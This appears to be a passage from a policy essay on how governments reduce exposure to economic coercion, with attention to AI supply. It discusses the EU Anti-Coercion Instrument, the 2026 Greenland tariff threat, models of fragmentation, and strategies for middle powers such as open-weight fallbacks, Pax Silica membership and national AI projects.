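If the threatened government faces pressure of 100 and the other side faces 20, the threatened government concedes something worth 40. It could halve that concession to 20 by lowering its own pressure to 60 through new suppliers, home production or a stockpile, or by making a counter-threat that raises the other side's pressure to 60. Public willingness to put up with shortages also lowers the pressure on the threatened government. The model assumes that concessions can be any size, which fits tariffs better than alliances.

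Finding more suppliers, as Hirschman advised, is often the cheapest way to reduce dependence. It can take only months if other sellers have spare supply, as Germany found with gas in 2022, but much longer if someone has to open a new mine. After its rare earth shortage in 2010, Japan helped finance the Australian mining company Lynas. Over roughly a decade, China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent. Japan continued to rely on China for some of the scarcest metals, so China's 2026 export controls could still hurt it.

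Home production is usually the most expensive method, because a country gives up the savings of buying from specialists. It is also slow. The EU announced its AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running models, in February 2025, and the first should open around mid-2028. Home production can also create a new dependence. Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because American export controls held up the Nvidia chips (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026, *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*).

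A stockpile can replace lost imports from the first day of a stoppage, but only until it runs out. Oil-importing members of the International Energy Agency must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. They pay for the oil and its storage whether or not a crisis comes. A reserve of AI chips would cost more to maintain, because chips become outdated within a few years.

Gaining control of something the other side needs takes the longest. ASML worked for about two decades before its most advanced chipmaking machines were ready for mass production, so a government cannot create such a company quickly enough to respond to a threat.

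### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU can also threaten to retaliate. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, which took effect in December 2023, applies when a foreign country restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular policy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) lays down the procedure:

1. The European Commission examines the case, normally within four months.
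2. The Council, where the member governments sit, decides whether it is coercion, normally within ten weeks. This takes a qualified majority, which Houthoff's *The EU’s Anti-Coercion Instrument* gives as 15 of the 27 states with 65 per cent of the EU's population.
3. The Commission asks the foreign country to stop and offers talks. It normally has up to six months to judge whether countermeasures are justified.
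4. The Commission adopts countermeasures after putting them to a committee of member states, which can block them. They normally take effect within three months.

A case that used all of this time would last about 15 months. The law allows ten kinds of response, including tariffs, export restrictions, exclusion from public contracts, and limits on services, investment, banking and intellectual property. The response must not exceed the harm to the EU. If the foreign country has only made a threat, the EU can adopt countermeasures that start on the day the country carries it out. This should make retaliation more believable, since governments would not have to summon the courage to approve it during a crisis.

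The best opportunity to use the instrument so far came in January 2026. President Trump threatened Denmark, five other EU members, Britain and Norway with rising tariffs until the United States could buy Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory, according to Reuters' *EU Fights Back Against Tariffs to Pressure Greenland Surrender* (2026). *The EU could fire a never-before-used ‘trade bazooka’* (Ma, 2026) reports that the targets were NATO allies sending troops to the island. The threat was therefore aimed at something close to balancing. President Emmanuel Macron of France reportedly urged the EU to use the instrument.

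Trump dropped the tariffs within days, though only "for now", as Chatham House's *Trump’s Davos speech backed off escalation in Greenland* (2026) notes. EU leaders then met on 22 January but did not agree on whether to activate the instrument, according to Radio Moldova's *European leaders split over retaliatory tariffs following Trump's Greenland pivot* (2026). The prospect of retaliation may have influenced Trump, but the EU had an easier way to retaliate than using the instrument. It had suspended tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, which would have taken effect if it had let the suspension expire on 7 February, according to The Parliament Magazine's *As Trump ramps up 'coercive' push for Greenland*.

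In June Trump threatened 100 per cent tariffs on EU countries that were planning new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. The threat also seems to fit the legal definition of coercion.

In *Europe needs new trade tools*, written in November, Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) still thought the main obstacle to using the instrument was political. In GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, Schaupp blames the early vote in the Council, which lets governments that fear retaliation stop a case before anyone has proposed a countermeasure. He counted 27 episodes of coercion against EU members since 2016, and the broadest hit only seven states, well short of the 15 needed to win the vote. He would let the Commission decide what counts as coercion and leave governments in control of the response. The count doesn't prove that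 a vote would fail, because a state that was not targeted may support one that was. Some of the episodes also happened before the instrument existed.

The Commission plans to present two further measures in December 2026. One is a fund or similar mechanism to support members that suffer coercion, and the other, DiversifyEU, is meant to encourage companies to buy critical goods from more than one country. Zurstrassen and Schaupp think DiversifyEU could target narrow categories of goods in which imports are too concentrated, without naming China.

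### How protection can leave every country poorer

A country that protects its own economy can harm others. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a world in which one dominant country provides a service, such as a payment system, that becomes more useful as more countries join. Every other country can build a version that only its own firms use. Governments first choose how much to rely on the foreign service. The dominant country then makes demands and threatens to cut off anyone who refuses.

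Suppose the shared system is worth 100 to each country, and a country that has neglected its own system would be left with 70 if it lost access. The dominant country can then demand concessions worth up to 30. If a government restricts the foreign system and builds up its own, it gets 80 and nobody can threaten it with a cut-off. Because 80 is better than 70, every government does this, and each ends up with 80 instead of the 100 it could have had without coercion. Each departure also makes the shared system less useful to the countries still in it, a loss that the departing government ignores.

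The dominant country loses too. If it could credibly promise never to demand more than 10, the others would stay and keep 90 each, and it would collect 10 from each instead of nothing. In the model, a dominant power can therefore gain by accepting international rules that limit its own threats.

Complete separation follows from a simplified version of the model, in which all other countries are alike. Clayton and colleagues also find that much smaller steps can provide a good deal of security, because a supplier's power rises steeply as it approaches control of the whole market. If its share falls from 95 to 85 per cent, the alternative supply triples, from 5 to 15 per cent, which may be enough for a medium-sized country. They conclude that countries should diversify their suppliers of the few goods and services that one power almost completely controls, and leave most other trade alone.

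### Strategies for middle powers in AI

In AI, "middle powers" are influential countries that can't match the United States or China. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) suggests that they could specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two leaders, share resources, or hedge by combining technology from several countries. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends "modular sovereignty", which means building alternatives at the most important points and accepting dependence elsewhere. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* draws on a workshop that Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held five days after the June suspension.

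Chatham House and Brookings both doubt that a national AI model can make a country fully independent. Chatham House thinks middle powers are unlikely to develop one without outside help. Brookings proposes pooling the largest training projects and concentrating on AI for robots and factories, where American companies are less entrenched. But China is already strong there, and installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. South Korea has done better than its resources would suggest. Its science ministry counted eight notable South Korean models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

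Open-weight models are a cheaper fallback. Chatham House considers them much better than closed foreign models, though still a form of dependence, and Brookings suggests keeping them ready in case a supplier restricts access. Stanford FSI stresses that nobody knows whether they will keep up with the best closed models. Many countries still need to work out which tasks "good enough" AI can handle and which require a frontier model.

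Formal access guarantees would help with tasks that require a frontier model. Chatham House advises states that align with a superpower to get written terms, including the conditions under which the superpower may suspend service. Its example is the United Arab Emirates, which used its money and energy to obtain advanced American models and a huge data centre. Stanford FSI is more sceptical, because many governments don't regard the United States as a reliable long-term partner. A poor country with nothing Washington wants would also struggle to get a guarantee.

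Middle powers could bargain with scarce inputs such as chipmaking machines, minerals or cheap electricity. Chatham House thinks energy may give them the most leverage, since electricity shortages could limit even American developers by 2030. Brookings warns against using such inputs as threats, but hopes both sides will show restraint because they know they depend on each other.

Stanford FSI adds that such leverage may work only once, because AI providers will look for other sources after a country threatens them. How much this matters depends on how quickly they can switch. A data centre operator could choose another country with cheap electricity for its next site, but replacing ASML could take a decade or more. A government with such leverage would be wise to save it for when its alliances or defence are threatened, instead of using it in a tariff dispute.

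### What governments have built and signed

On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories. Brookings puts the public funding at up to €10 billion, with at least €20 billion more expected from private investors, for a total of about $35 billion over several years. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, or about $35 billion every 18 days, though not all of it is for AI.

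Japan's main project, Noetra, has 44 investors and plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. If each chip draws about two kilowatts, together they will need about 55 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. American companies are building computing clusters measured in gigawatts, or thousands of megawatts. Noetra expects its first major model around fiscal year 2028 and one for robots around 2030.

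Noetra, like most such projects, will still depend on American chips. Meinhardt and colleagues found that the "sovereign" products of the big American technology companies often change the form of a customer's dependence without ending it. Nvidia reportedly earns about $30 billion a year from sovereign AI. Owning the chips still helps, because Washington can block the next delivery more easily than it can disable chips already running in Japan.

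Governments could also influence the market as customers. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, 200 times the public money for the gigafactories. On 3 June the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would have these authorities consider more than price when buying cloud and AI services. The act is not yet law, and Brookings doubts that the current draft would change much.

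The EU moved closer to the American system in late June, when it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI. Reiners reports that France dropped its opposition after informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American export controls on chips. The EU got no assurance about its access to American chips and models.

Membership in Pax Silica may come to limit whom else a country can work with. In August Reuters reported on a draft letter in which the State Department said that countries can't combine membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, but Brookings notes that the wording could also cover a project among middle powers. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. If it enforced such a rule, a group that protects its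 members against Chinese pressure would also make it harder for them to hedge.

According to Reiners, the EU and Canada were considering a partnership by October to strengthen their bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. Canada would bring cheap, clean electricity, a cold climate that reduces cooling costs, and the AI developer Cohere, but no alternative to Nvidia.

### The case against sovereignty programmes

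Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary who designed Pax Silica, considers these programmes self-defeating. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, he imagines forty governments each paying for a national cloud and a national model in markets too small to support them. He argues that by the time they have copied one breakthrough, American companies will have made the next. He wants allies to contribute what they do best and buy the rest from one another. He cites 5G, for which American companies bought radio equipment from allies and built profitable software on top of it.

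Helberg is right about the waste, which also appears in the model by Clayton and colleagues. But in their model the waste comes from the dominant country's threats, and the remedy is for that country to limit them, which Helberg doesn't propose. His 5G example supports his critics, since the United States kept out China's Huawei and bought from Swedish and Finnish companies, whose governments were in no position to coerce it. The State Department also has a commercial interest in the argument. Görgen (2026) reports in *How Trump's Data Regulation Crackdown Undermines Digital Sovereignty* that in February the department told its diplomats to oppose other countries' data sovereignty laws.

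The policy writer Anton Leicht agrees that middle powers can't build frontier AI, but he wants them to plan their imports instead of trusting the market. They would host data centres for American developers and get guaranteed access in return. He distinguishes three risks. A developer might raise prices, which matters less if customers can switch. Providers might ration scarce computing power, so it helps to buy from several of them. A government might cut off access completely. For that case, he recommends secure national computers for defence and a second-rank developer, such as France's Mistral, as a shared fallback for European allies.

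He also warns that a national champion can do harm if its government forces officials and companies to use an inferior product, or puts off better arrangements because it believes the champion will soon catch up.

The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, thinks trading concessions for access would leave Europe weaker. She criticises another of Leicht's essays, which proposes combining European factories with American AI models. She argues that a model running a factory would learn its processes, prices and trade secrets. Once the factory depended on that model, its owner would have no alternative and the provider could take most of the profit. She expects that no contract would prevent this, and compares it to how European businesses came to depend on American app stores and search engines.

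Caffarra's warning is convincing for a factory that cannot change models, but less so for one that keeps its own data and can install another model, as Leicht also recommends. She probably goes too far in dismissing contracts, since companies routinely enforce them against each other, though they do little against the developer's government.

| Strategy | Protects against a single developer? | Protects against an American cut-off? |
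|---|---|---|
| Contracts with several American developers | Yes | No |
| A guarantee from the US government | Partly | Only if Washington keeps its word |
| An open-weight model on the state's own computers | Yes | Yes, but the model ages and the chips need replacing |
| A national model | Yes | Yes, with the same limits and at much greater cost |
| Control of a scarce input | Partly | It may deter one, perhaps only once |

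### How much independence is enough

A state can be free to oppose the United States without matching it in AI, as long as it has a usable fallback. Work by Clayton and colleagues suggests that the first usable alternative provides much of the security, while catching up with the leaders would cost far more. Brookings thinks its full programme would cost several hundred billion dollars. Adapting an open-weight model for the armed forces, power grid and hospitals, and buying enough chips to run it, should cost a small fraction of that and could be done well before the first gigafactory opens.

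Such a fallback would be most useful for external balancing, because a government can sign an alliance or open a base without the best AI. It would help less with internal balancing, because defending military networks may require a frontier model. It also would not reduce other kinds of dependence. Even with excellent AI of its own, Denmark would still have faced Trump's tariffs in January 2026 and relied on American forces for its defence against Russia.
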